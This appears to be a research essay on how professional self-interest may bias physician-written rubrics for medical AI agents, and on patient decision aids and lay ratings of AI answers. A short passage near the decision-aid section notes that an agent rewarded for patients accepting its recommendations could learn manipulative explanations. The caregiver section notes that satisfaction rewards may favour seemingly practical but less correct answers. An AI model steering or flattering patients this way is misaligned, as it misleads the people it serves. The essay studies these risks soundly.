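In most hospitals, the caesarean rate was 2.14 percentage points, or about 7%, lower for physicians than for other mothers after adjustment for health and background. The whole difference came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on during labour, when guidelines are often vague and a woman can't easily get a second opinion. Physicians' adjusted rates were the same in the insurer's hospitals as in the others, although only 520 physicians gave birth in the insurer's hospitals. Physicians and their babies also had fewer complications. Physicians may differ from other mothers in unrecorded ways, such as how much risk they accept, but such differences seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

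Texas Public Radio (2013) reported that Johnson thought the obstetricians were probably unaware of the influence. The same could be true of a physician who writes rubrics. She earns nothing from the visits or operations her criteria recommend, but years of fees may have shaped her idea of ordinary care, and she would sincerely deny that money had influenced it.

### Loyalty to a speciality

Men with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, which urologists perform, and radiotherapy, which radiation oncologists provide. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) reports a postal survey of randomly sampled US specialists, answered by 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. For men with a moderately abnormal tumour confined to the prostate who were expected to live more than ten years, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of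 radiation oncologists considered the two treatments equivalent. The two groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so disagreement about those risks probably doesn't explain the difference.

Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Two specialists two recommendations*, studied the advice given to 108 real patients who each saw both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation made up 68% of the radiation oncologists'. The two specialists agreed for only 33 of the men (30.6%). Both saw the same patients, so the difference can't be explained by healthier men going to surgeons. More than a third of the men received a treatment that only one of their doctors had recommended.

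Records of which treatment men receive are harder to interpret. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* cites data on 85,088 men with early prostate cancer, in which the type of specialist a man saw was strongly associated with his treatment. But a man who already wants radiotherapy may seek out a radiation oncologist, and a study of 167 patients concluded that patients' preferences and doctors' bias probably both played a part.

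Specialists may favour the treatments they provide mainly for reasons other than money. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990), in *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced*, followed up a survey that asked British, Canadian and American specialists how they would want to be treated if they had one of six cancers. The specialists disagreed widely, even though doctors earn no fee from choosing their own treatment. The researchers then sent all 227 of them a summary of their colleagues' choices, and most of those who replied kept their original preference. Training and experience seem to produce firm beliefs that change little when specialists learn that their colleagues disagree.

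A group of urologists writing a rubric might therefore give 10 points for recommending surgery, and any test of agreement among them would show that they agreed. Adding radiation oncologists would expose the disagreement between the specialities. But in the 2000 survey, neither group favoured watchful waiting, in which the doctor monitors the cancer and treats it only if it gets worse, except for some men with less than ten years to live and very mild disease. Even a panel split evenly between the two specialities would have given watchful waiting few points. Urologists have since come to recommend monitoring more often, but a developer can't assume that two rival specialities will cover every option between them.

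### Liability and territory

The evidence on fear of lawsuits is weaker and mixed. In the childbirth research that Johnson and Rehavi summarise, two studies found that greater legal risk slightly increased caesareans, one found no effect and another found a sizeable decrease. The decrease makes sense if doctors also fear being sued for an unnecessary operation.

An agent's developer has its own legal worries. The company might want its agent to recommend a referral even if the physicians on the project thought it unnecessary, so that it could later show it had told the user to see a doctor. A rubric could then favour referral because of the developer's interest rather than the profession's.

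The evidence is weakest on whether specialities use their standards to keep other doctors out of their work. Clemens and Gottlieb found modest signs that higher fees led doctors who were not radiologists to provide more MRI scans. Money can therefore draw doctors into another speciality's work, but this doesn't show that the speciality writes its standards to exclude them. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a 2022 framework under which guideline panels should consider whether members would benefit through their professional status or through more business for their institutions. That is sensible, but it doesn't show how much such interests matter.

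None of these estimates covers planners or ambulance staff, whose incentives could be quite different. A planning consultant who hopes for more work from property developers has a financial reason to write standards that developers like. A salaried dispatcher earns nothing extra by sending another vehicle but may fear blame for not sending one. To find out whether either incentive affects a standard, researchers would need a case like the change in Medicare's fees, where the incentive changed but the public's needs did not.

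### Conflicts on guideline panels

Professional self-interest is most likely to reach a rubric through clinical guidelines, since Kaul and Khurshid traced most of HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria to them. Many guideline authors have ties to companies. A 2019 review cited in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* found a reported financial conflict in 45% of guidelines and undisclosed financial conflicts among 32% of authors.

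The share of guideline authors with declared financial conflicts varies greatly even within one disease. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined guidelines on controlling blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. For the American Diabetes Association's guideline, 94% of authors disclosed a financial conflict, and 63% had an interest in a company that made a patented drug the guideline recommended. England's NICE disclosed no financial conflicts among its guideline's authors. An organisation can evidently produce a guideline without authors who declare such ties.

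It is much less certain whether the ties change the recommendations. A 2020 review found that guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely as those without to make favourable recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. If panels without conflicts recommended a drug half the time, the best estimate is that panels with conflicts would recommend it 63% of the time, but the evidence is also compatible with figures from about 47% to 85%. An increase from 50% to 63% would be large enough to worry about, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

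This research also concentrates on financial relationships with companies. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies, all of which examined guideline authors' financial relationships with drug companies. One also looked at diagnostic-testing and insurance companies. In most of these studies, a urologist with no such relationships would have counted as free of conflict even if he made his living from the operation he recommended.

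### Advice to see a professional

If professional self-interest does reach AI rubrics, it might appear in criteria that reward an agent for telling people to see a professional. Such advice can save a life, but it can also bring in income, protect someone from a lawsuit or keep work within the profession. In PanCanBench's vitamin C example, giving this advice earned nearly a quarter of the points.

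*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how much the referral criteria affect scores. In September 2026 the researchers put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against the physicians' rubrics. On questions where a poor answer could do the most harm, they earned 52.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness. Removing the referral criteria lowered that score to 35.9%. On medium-risk questions, the score fell only from 43.4% to 41.3%.

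They used keywords such as "see a doctor" and "call 911" to find the referral criteria, then subtracted their points from both the points earned and the points available. Suppose a rubric gives 8 of its 20 points for referral, and an answer earns all 8 but only 4 of the other 12. Its score drops from 12/20 (60%) to 4/12 (33%), though the answer is the same, because the new score leaves out the part it did well.

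However, the two scores don't cover the same questions, because the researchers had to drop 247 Overviews that had no accuracy or completeness criteria left after the removal. The dropped Overviews were probably answers to simple emergency questions, which the Overviews handled well. Among the high-risk questions, 143 had only two or three criteria. If all 143 were dropped and had averaged 95%, dropping them would by itself have lowered the score from 52.4% to about 41%. To isolate the effect of the referral points, the researchers would need to compare both scores on the questions that remained.

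Even a clean comparison would not show why physicians wrote the criteria. High-risk questions included the emergency theme, where the Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time, and concern for safety is the obvious reason to reward that. The Overviews' errors were also a good reason to send people elsewhere. Where the physicians' rubric named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical expertise, also urge Google to switch off the Overviews or refer people to a doctor when questions become too complex or risky. People can therefore want the same criterion without having a financial interest in consultations.

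The other recent evidence concerns less urgent questions. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) wrote 50 questions about escitalopram, a common antidepressant, ranging from how the drug works to whether a father with Alzheimer's disease and heart disease could safely take it. The researchers' own model, MIND, could answer 38 of them. Ten psychiatrists judged MIND's and ChatGPT's answers to those 38 questions. They also judged whether the patient needed to discuss each question with a doctor, and said yes 84.5% of the time.

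The psychiatrists' views did not correlate significantly with whether the models referred the patient. The correlation was 0.14 for MIND and 0.23 for ChatGPT, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But with 38 questions, a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a modest relationship. Correlations are also hard to detect when nearly all the judgements are the same. The psychiatrists' ratings agreed only slightly with one another, so the models had no firm standard to match.

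The 84.5% figure could reflect professional self-interest, but the psychiatrists may also have been thinking of a patient at risk of suicide, or of one taking other drugs that the question didn't mention. They also knew that AI had written the answers, which could have made them more cautious. The study had no comparison group of pharmacists, nurses or patients, and it didn't measure whether patients who saw a doctor did any better.

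The motives would be easier to separate if researchers compared criteria from people with different incentives.

| Possible motive | Where referral would earn the most points | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Where delay or a wrong answer does serious harm | Health of similar people who did and did not receive the advice |
| Income | For optional visits that pay well | Criteria from salaried doctors and from doctors paid by the visit |
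| Fear of a lawsuit | Where a patient might sue, even if a visit adds little | Criteria from places with high and low legal risk |
| Loyalty to a speciality | Where the writer's own speciality offers a treatment | Criteria from two specialities for the same patients |
| Territory | Where a nurse or pharmacist could also help | Criteria from doctors, nurses and pharmacists |

The Medicare results suggest looking for self-interest first in criteria for optional care, where fees had the most effect. A criterion that sends every patient with a simple question about a tablet to a specialist is a much better place to look than one that sends someone with crushing chest pain to hospital, though the specialist referral may still be sound advice.

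### Professional ethics and other people's interests

Defenders of professional standards reply that ethics restrain self-interest, and the evidence partly supports them. The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money* describes an experiment in which the care medical students provided depended on the patients' health as well as on the method and level of payment. The Medicare study also fits, since dialysis and cancer procedures would probably have responded more to payment if doctors cared only about income.

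Peer review is a less convincing safeguard. Colleagues can catch a wrong dose or an eccentric opinion, but they tend to share the interests of the person they are checking. In the prostate survey, 93% of urologists recommended surgery, so most reviewers from the same specialty would have agreed with that recommendation. Review by another profession, or by people who pay for the visits, would be more useful.

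Patients and their organisations have interests of their own. A patients' charity that relied on donations from a drug's maker might be slow to write a criterion about the drug's side effects, and residents who write a planning rubric may want to protect the value of their homes. Replacing professionals with the people affected would therefore exchange one set of interests for another. Anyone who writes criteria should disclose who funds them and what they stand to gain.

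### Checks on a rubric's authors

Developers could copy the rules that guideline panels use for conflicts of interest. According to *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology*, the usual advice is to exclude people with conflicts where possible and to appoint a chair who has none. If the chair's conflict is unavoidable, a neutral specialist in research methods should share the role. The paper also warns that disclosures often fail to explain how a conflict could have affected a recommendation. For example, a member may name a company but not the product concerned. Rubric writers could disclose their interests for each criterion, so that readers would know, for example, that a surgeon wrote the criterion that rewards surgery.

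Some panels apply these rules more strictly than others. For its guideline on cow's milk allergy, *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action*, the organisation had an independent, anonymous committee judge conflicts of interest and appointed a panel on which most members had none. *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, which two European medical societies approved in November 2025, had looser rules. Members heard about one another's conflicts before discussing a question, but those with conflicts could still vote. Nobody could assess the quality of studies they had helped to write.

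*Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* sets out a broader approach for guidelines on diet. NutriRECS panels include patients and community members alongside doctors, dietitians and researchers. NutriRECS screens members for financial ties, and for having published on the topic or expressed strong beliefs about it. Screening for beliefs could catch the specialist's loyalty that financial disclosure misses. But if applied strictly to the people writing a rubric, it would exclude the researchers who know most about a treatment, and perhaps the patient whose strong views come from having lived with it. A developer could instead let such people give evidence to the panel without setting the rubric's points.

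There is little evidence that these measures work. It isn't certain that conflicts of interest change recommendations, so excluding conflicted members might not change them either. In Moore and colleagues' study, telling specialists that their colleagues disagree did little to change the specialists' preferences. *The effect of selection and referral biases* notes that several organisations now recommend that men with early prostate cancer see both a urologist and a radiation oncologist before treatment. This shows the patient the disagreement, but he still has to decide which doctor's advice to follow.

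Better evidence supports giving patients enough knowledge to question the advice. In California, the mothers who knew most about childbirth had the same caesarean rate regardless of the hospital's incentives. An agent can't teach someone that much medicine in one conversation, but a rubric could reward it for explaining why a visit is needed, how soon, and whether seeing a nurse or pharmacist would be enough. The rubric should also deduct points for needless referrals. Hish and colleagues similarly checked whether an answer referred patients when, and only when, there was a reason to.

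That study also shows why someone other than the developer should apply such a rubric. The researchers built MIND and wrote the rubric, and automated grading against that rubric put MIND first on all six measures, including safety and appropriate referral. The psychiatrists found no significant difference in safety and preferred ChatGPT's answers 57.6% of the time, though they rated MIND's answers as more complete, so the rubric may have captured a real strength. Without the psychiatrists' ratings, readers would have had only the researchers' rubric to go by.

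## What trials of shared decision-making show about informed preferences

Patients who set the weights in an agent's objective need to know roughly what each option would do for them, and some don't. In Group Health Research Institute's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012), the chief of orthopedics at Group Health, an American health system, recalls a patient who expected a new joint to make him his tennis club's singles champion again. His wish for surgery was poor evidence of how he weighed pain relief against a long recovery, because he was wrong about what the operation could do for him.

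Researchers have run more than 200 trials of ways to inform patients before they choose. Most involved shared decision-making, in which the clinician supplies the evidence and the patient explains what matters to her. The trials help show whether information changes what people want and whether the change lasts.

### Preference-sensitive decisions

The American physician John Wennberg found that neighbouring areas with similar populations could have very different rates of the same operation. Local doctors' habits seemed to explain much of the difference. He distinguished treatments that nearly every patient with a condition should have from "preference-sensitive" ones, where the best option depends on how the patient values the results. *A randomized study of telephonic care support in populations at risk* (Veroff, Ochoa-Arvelo and Venator, 2013) gives back pain and arthritis of the joints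 as examples, because no single treatment is clearly best and each has its own risks and benefits.

Knee replacement relieves pain for most people. But recovery takes about three months, the artificial joint lasts 10 to 20 years, and about 12% of people who have the whole joint replaced are dissatisfied with the result. A woman whose knee keeps her awake every night may still want the surgery, while another with a similar X-ray who can still walk her dog may prefer to wait.

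### How a decision aid works

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options and the likely results of each, and helps patients work out which results matter most to them. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish booklet that surgeons use during consultations with people who have severe arthritis of the hip or knee.

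The surgeon first tells the patient that she has a choice and that her view counts. They then go through cards listing the advantages and disadvantages of joint replacement and of treatment without surgery. The cards come with simple figures on surgical risks, how long artificial joints last and what to expect from either treatment. The booklet also contains other patients' stories. Finally, the surgeon helps her think about her preferences before they decide.

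Patients use most other aids by themselves, often at home. *Patient, surgeon, and healthcare purchaser views on the use of decision* explains that a decision aid, unlike an ordinary leaflet, always includes the option of no further treatment. Some aids also send the patient's answers to the clinic. Stacey, Hawker and colleagues (2014), in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report*, tested one that gave the surgeon a report of the patient's preferences. An agent could take weights from a report like this.

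To test whether the Danish booklet worked, the researchers asked patients five factual questions a week later. One was how many of 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement, with 30, 50, 70 and 90 as possible answers. They also asked patients which treatment they preferred and checked their medical records six months after the consultation. A decision counted as good if the patient scored above 60% on the questions and had received the treatment they preferred. Patients who were unsure of their preference counted as not having received their preferred treatment.

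### Knowledge, values and health

The 2024 edition of the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could include general information, and rates the certainty of the findings using GRADE.

| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
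|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a knowledge test | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

The match between patients' values and their choices matters most for setting the weights in an AI agent's objectives. If 30 of every 100 patients made a well-matched choice under usual care, about 53 would do so with a decision aid (confidence interval 43 to 64). Using an aid during a consultation added only about a minute and a half.

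No one has shown that these better-matched choices improve health. The previous edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) found no apparent difference in anxiety, general health or condition-specific health. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues) reviewed 58 trials and also found no effect on quality of life, though most of that evidence was of low or very low certainty.

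Average health may be the wrong thing to measure. If one patient accepts more pain to avoid an operation and another has the operation to reduce pain, both may get what they want while the average stays the same. A better test would score each patient on the result she cared about most, such as being able to kneel in the garden. NZ Doctor's *Helping patients make informed healthcare decisions*, a summary of the 2024 review, reports that no study measured outcomes linked to preferences in this way.

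### Surgery rates after decision aids

In 2009 Group Health began giving videos about arthritis treatment to candidates for joint replacement. David Arterburn and colleagues compared 9,515 patients from before and after the change, adjusting for age, severity and other factors. In 2012 they reported that the rate of knee replacement over six months had fallen by 38% and the rate of hip replacement by 26%. The earlier patients saw an orthopedic provider between January 2007 and July 2008, and the later ones between January 2009 and mid-July 2010, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Introducing Decision Aids at Group Health Was Linked to Sharply Lower Hip* (2012).

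A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the videos from everything else that changed. A recession had begun by the second period and may have led some people to put off surgery. The National Academy of Medicine's *Creating a Culture to Promote Shared Decision Making at Group Health* (2013) describes Group Health's effort to make its staff more committed to shared decision-making, which may also have changed what surgeons recommended.

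The number of patients who received the videos also casts doubt on the simplest explanation. Fierce Healthcare's *Shared decision making lowers elective surgery rates, costs* reports that 41% of eligible hip patients and only 28% of eligible knee patients received them. If the knee patients who received a video would otherwise have had surgery as often as the rest, the overall knee surgery rate would have fallen by 28% even if all of them had refused surgery, well short of the 38% drop. The clinics may have given the videos mainly to patients who were close to having surgery, or something else may also have lowered the rate.

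Later research with a comparison group was less encouraging. Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Shared decision making in routine clinical use may not result in fewer*, compared American patients who had used decision aids with others in the same health systems who had not, and concluded that the aids may not reduce hip and knee surgery. The estimated effect on surgery in randomised trials has also shrunk from one review to the next. The first row below comes from the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. A ratio of 1 means that aids made no difference.

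| Review | Trials | Share choosing surgery with an aid, relative to usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2014 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Cochrane, 2017 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Cheng and colleagues, all elective surgery | 42 | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1.04 |
| Cheng and colleagues, joint replacement | 6 | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.15 |

The trend reflects differences in the operations each review covers as well as new evidence, and Cheng and colleagues rate the certainty of their overall estimate as very low. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that informed patients want less surgery. They may sometimes want more, particularly where people who would benefit have been missing out.

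The Danish trial suggests that patients sometimes postpone surgery rather than refuse it. Pedersen and colleagues randomly assigned 20 surgeons to use the booklet or continue as usual, and analysed results for 581 patients. Surgeons initially scheduled surgery for 65% of patients in the booklet group and 87% in the other group. By six months, 79% and 88% had undergone surgery, and chance could explain the remaining difference (P = 0.08). The Group Health study also stopped at six months, so it would have missed any later operations.

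The booklet did not improve the trial's main measure, the share of patients who were well informed and received the treatment they preferred. That share was 43% in the booklet group and 44% in the other group, and 58% of patients in each group were well informed. One possible reason is that patients had little time to take in the information. Among the trials that Cheng and colleagues reviewed, aids that patients used by themselves improved knowledge, while an aid delivered by a clinician did not. But only one trial of a clinician-delivered aid measured knowledge, so this is weak evidence for choosing one kind of aid over the other.

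### How many patients want to decide

Many people want to be consulted about their treatment but don't want to make the final decision. In a survey of 2,765 American adults that Wendy Levinson and colleagues published in 2005, 96% wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion, and 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. So at least 48% wanted the doctor to consult them and then decide, which is different from asking the doctor to apply his own priorities. An agent could ask such a patient what matters to her and then choose a treatment on her behalf.

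Illness may also change how much say people want in their treatment. In a 1992 Canadian study by Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan, 59% of people newly diagnosed with cancer wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. Among members of the public, 64% thought they would want to choose for themselves if they developed cancer. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to ask patients rather than healthy volunteers.

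Some patients probably delegate because they feel they know too little. In the Cochrane review, people given decision aids were 28% less likely than those given usual care to leave the decision to the clinician. If 25 of every 100 people would delegate under usual care, about 18 would with an aid. Most of those who would have delegated still did, so an agent that insisted that everyone decide for themselves would ignore a common preference.

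People may also care about only some parts of a decision. Williams, Farquharson and colleagues (2016), in *Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, surveyed 14,587 people receiving talking therapy from the National Health Service in England and Wales. About 73% had a preference about the time of their appointments, but only 52% had one about the type of therapy. An agent could let a patient set her own weight on convenience and use default weights for the other parts of the decision. The defaults should come from informed patients in a similar position, because using a doctor's weights would bring back the difference between doctors' and patients' priorities that patients' weights are meant to remove.

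### Whether preferred treatments work better

Supporters of patients' weights sometimes argue that people recover better when they get the treatment they want. In the therapy survey, 91% of patients who had enough choice about the type of therapy agreed that the therapy helped them cope, compared with 60% of those who wanted more choice.

The difference is large, but the survey asked about choice and benefit at the same time, so a patient whose therapy had failed might have blamed the lack of choice. The same pattern appeared for appointment times, where the figures were 86% and 65%. An inconvenient hour seems unlikely to make that much difference by itself, so general dissatisfaction probably affected both answers. Only 19% of the people who received the questionnaire were included in the analysis. Patients with no preference about the type of therapy did nearly as well as those who got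 their preference, with 85% reporting that it helped.

Alshyab, Alrawashdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Receiving preferred treatments may improve low back pain outcomes*, followed 205 patients through three weeks of physiotherapy at military hospitals in Jordan. Therapists chose the treatments without knowing what patients preferred, and 131 patients happened to receive treatments they favoured. After adjustment for disability at the start, their pain fell by 0.87 points more than the other patients' on a scale from 0 to 10, less than the 2-point change the researchers consider clinically important. On a 100-point disability scale, the difference was 4.64 points, also below the 12.72 they consider meaningful.

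These thresholds describe a change that one patient would notice, so an average difference of 0.87 could still include some people who benefited a lot. However, the study wasn't randomised, and the patients who didn't receive a preferred treatment were already more disabled at the start. The questionnaire that measured preference also asked whether patients thought each treatment was credible and effective, and someone who expects a treatment to work may report less pain afterwards, whether or not they would have chosen it. Alshyab and colleagues cite a 2008 review of eight randomised trials in which people who received their preferred treatment also tended to do better, so there may be a real effect, but it is too small and uncertain to be the main reason for using patients' weights.

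### Weights before and after information

Information can change which treatment a patient wants without changing her priorities. In the Danish trial, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much each of three goals mattered to them.

| | With the booklet | Usual consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of relieving pain | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Importance of not being limited | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Importance of avoiding surgery | 3.7 | 3.1 |
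| Preferred surgery | 65% | 76% |

The two groups gave almost the same importance ratings, yet fewer patients in the booklet group preferred surgery. The groups may have had the same goals but different ideas of how well surgery would serve them. Alternatively, ratings of general importance may be too crude to detect a real change in how much each goal matters to patients, since nearly everyone gives pain relief a 9 or a 10. Knee patients in the booklet group also rated their own health better at the start, with a median of 65 out of 100 compared with 50, so they may have needed an operation less. The comparison was exploratory, and the surgeons knew which group they were in when they recruited patients.

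An invented example shows why the distinction matters for an agent. Suppose a patient gives a weight of w to pain relief and 1 − w to avoiding the burden of surgery, which she scores at 4. She should choose surgery if

w × relief > (1 − w) × 4.

Her w is 0.4. If she believes the operation will give her 8 points of relief, surgery scores higher, 3.2 to 2.4. If the true figure for someone like her is 4, surgery scores lower, 1.6 to 2.4. Correcting that one fact reverses her choice, even though her w is still 0.4.

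Suppose a developer sees only that she clicked on "surgery" and assumes that she knew the true figure. He will conclude that her w is above 0.5, because 4 points of relief would justify the burden only above that value. An agent that uses this weight will recommend operations she would refuse if she understood them. More clicks from equally misinformed patients would make the developer more confident in the wrong weight.

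A reward based on patients' satisfaction would do little to encourage an agent to inform them. In Cheng and colleagues' review, decision aids roughly doubled the share of patients whose choice matched their values, although the evidence for this was of very low certainty. But satisfaction with the decision rose by only 0.09 standard deviations immediately afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. A patient who never hears about an alternative has no reason to give the agent a lower rating for leaving it out.

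Developers should instead give patients the figures, check that they understand them, and only then ask for weights. The question about how many of 100 people have less pain after surgery is a good model for the check, because it tests knowledge of a fact and can't penalise patients for their values. If developers also record patients' weights before showing them the figures, they can find out whether the information changed patients' priorities or only their choice of treatment.

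What patients know and prefer may change over time. Across 15 trials that Cheng and colleagues combined, decision aids raised knowledge by 0.32 standard deviations soon after patients used them. In the four trials that tested knowledge one to six months later, the gain was only 0.10, which chance could explain. The gain may fade, though those four trials may have had smaller gains to begin with. In the Danish booklet group, surgery rose from 65% scheduled to 79% six months later, which suggests that some patients changed their minds or that their arthritis got worse. An agent that follows someone with a long-term condition should repeat the figures and the questions before each major decision.

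### Who writes the information

Whoever writes the information for patients can influence the weights they assign to outcomes, even if every fact in it is true. A writer can put the risks first, tell the story of one delighted patient, or state that 12 in 100 people are dissatisfied with a new knee without adding that 88 are not. Experts who lost the power to set those weights could regain much of it by writing the explanation patients read first.

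Financial interests can also influence the explanation. The Informed Medical Decisions Foundation developed Group Health's videos with Health Dialog, a company that marketed such programmes to health-care organisations, and both helped pay to introduce them. After the videos were introduced, the cost of caring for these patients fell by 12% to 21%, so an organisation that pays for operations has a reason to prefer an aid that discourages them. A company that makes artificial joints has the opposite interest. Group Health's staff described the videos as a balanced correction to such companies' advertisements. They may have been right, but they were not independent.

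The people who write decision aids probably do not share a bias against treatment. If they did, most aids should reduce it, but the trials found effects in both directions. In the 2017 Cochrane review, aids reduced the number of men choosing a blood test for prostate cancer by 12% but increased the number of people starting new diabetes drugs by 65%. In Cheng and colleagues' review, aids increased the choice of preventive operations, such as breast removal, by 12%. Each aid could still favour whatever its own writers preferred.

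Checking aids against published standards can catch some of this. The international standards described in *Journey through the Decades* call for balanced information on the options, an unbiased account of the outcomes and a method for clarifying values. All the aids in Cheng and colleagues' review described the good and bad features of each option, but only 11 met every criterion on a 16-item checklist, and half gave incomplete details of testing with patients. Omissions are harder to notice than slanted wording. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials, found that aids covered most of the benefits and harms but typically left out the properties of the tests, such as how often they miss a cancer or raise a false alarm.

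The problem is harder with an AI agent, because it writes a new explanation for each patient and nobody can review them all in advance. If its reward depends on patients accepting its recommendation, training may also reinforce explanations that make the recommendation easy to accept. Patients as well as experts should therefore help write the criteria for scoring its explanations.

Developers can also directly measure how much an explanation steers patients. Suppose surgeons and physiotherapists each write an accurate explanation of knee replacement, and the developer gives each version to a random half of a group of patients. If 70% choose surgery after reading the surgeons' version and 55% after reading the physiotherapists', the difference of about 15 percentage points comes from the wording and selection of facts, apart from chance. The two professions would then have to agree on a common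 version, with patients judging whether it answers their questions. Until they do, the developer should treat weights from either version as uncertain and have the agent show patients both.

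## What patients reward in AI answers and what they miss

Patients can help write the criteria for an agent's explanations only if they can tell a good explanation from a bad one, and researchers have seldom checked whether they can. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang and Ko) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers on health. The judges were usually panels of five or fewer clinicians from a single speciality. A few recent studies have asked patients, carers or other lay people instead, and some have compared their judgements with doctors'.

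### What satisfies caregivers

Many physician-written rubrics reward an answer for covering every relevant point. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a 2026 survey by Huang, Cecil and colleagues, tested whether caregivers want the same. The researchers asked 191 Americans who look after children to rate OpenAI's GPT-4o on its answers to 40 questions about common childhood infections. GPT-4o had answered in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver rated six answers, which produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

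Before reading any answers, the caregivers said how important each of eight qualities was to them. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for those qualities and for overall satisfaction. The qualities came from earlier evaluation schemes, most of which were based on experts' views or previous research. The researchers estimated how strongly each quality was associated with satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. An odds ratio of 2.53 for a quality means that one extra point for it multiplies the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53.

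| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Odds ratio for satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | High | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | High | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy | Low | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
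| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

The amount of detail in an answer (thoroughness) had a large effect, while the number of aspects it covered (comprehensiveness) had no detectable effect. The two overlap, so part of the effect estimated for one may belong to the other. Of the caregivers' 415 critical written comments, 120 complained that an answer was too long and 116 that it lacked detail. Caregivers who asked for more detail usually wanted something specific, such as what to do next, which symptoms to watch for, when to see a doctor, or the reason for a recommendation. A rubric written by caregivers would probably give more points for these details and fewer for covering everything.

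In their comments, caregivers also appreciated advice to see a professional when the answer discussed doses or serious symptoms, but some found it patronising when they had asked for a simple fact. They called answers too cold in 77 comments and too emotional in 37, and 18 people rejected any show of empathy from a machine. Giving empathy the same weight for every caregiver would therefore suit some and annoy others.

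The survey can't show whether caregivers would notice a wrong dose. "Accuracy" here meant how correct an answer seemed, and the researchers had already removed qualities that require medical knowledge to judge, such as potential harm. The estimates also suggest a risk in training an agent on satisfaction. If an answer gains a point for usefulness and loses one for accuracy, the odds of a higher satisfaction rating are multiplied by

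2.53 / 1.81 ≈ 1.4

so the reward would tend to favour the answer that seemed more practical but less correct. This calculation treats the associations as causes. Most answers also scored well for accuracy, so the survey says little about how caregivers would react to an answer they believed was wrong. Their statement beforehand that accuracy was among the most important qualities may be a better guide to that.

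### Parents and doctors reading the same text

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) compared parents' ratings with doctors'. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, summarised the daily notes on 50 patients in a children's heart intensive-care unit. Two cardiologists from a group of eight and two parents of heart patients from a group of ten rated each summary from 1 to 4, with the original notes beside it.

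The parents' three ratings of helpfulness averaged about 3.3. The cardiologists rated how helpful the summary would be to a family, and their average of 3.0 was statistically significantly lower (P = .007). They may have underestimated how much families would value the summaries. But they also judged the summaries' accuracy, which the parents did not, and on average they thought the summaries needed some revision. The parents may therefore have been pleased with summaries whose faults they couldn't see.

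The parents also rated the summaries as easy to read, although the text scored at a US tenth-grade reading level on a standard formula, well above the sixth to eighth grade specified in the prompt. Parents who are less confident readers might have disagreed. The ten volunteers were reading about other people's children and were more comfortable with language models than the doctors were. The significance test didn't account for each person rating several summaries.

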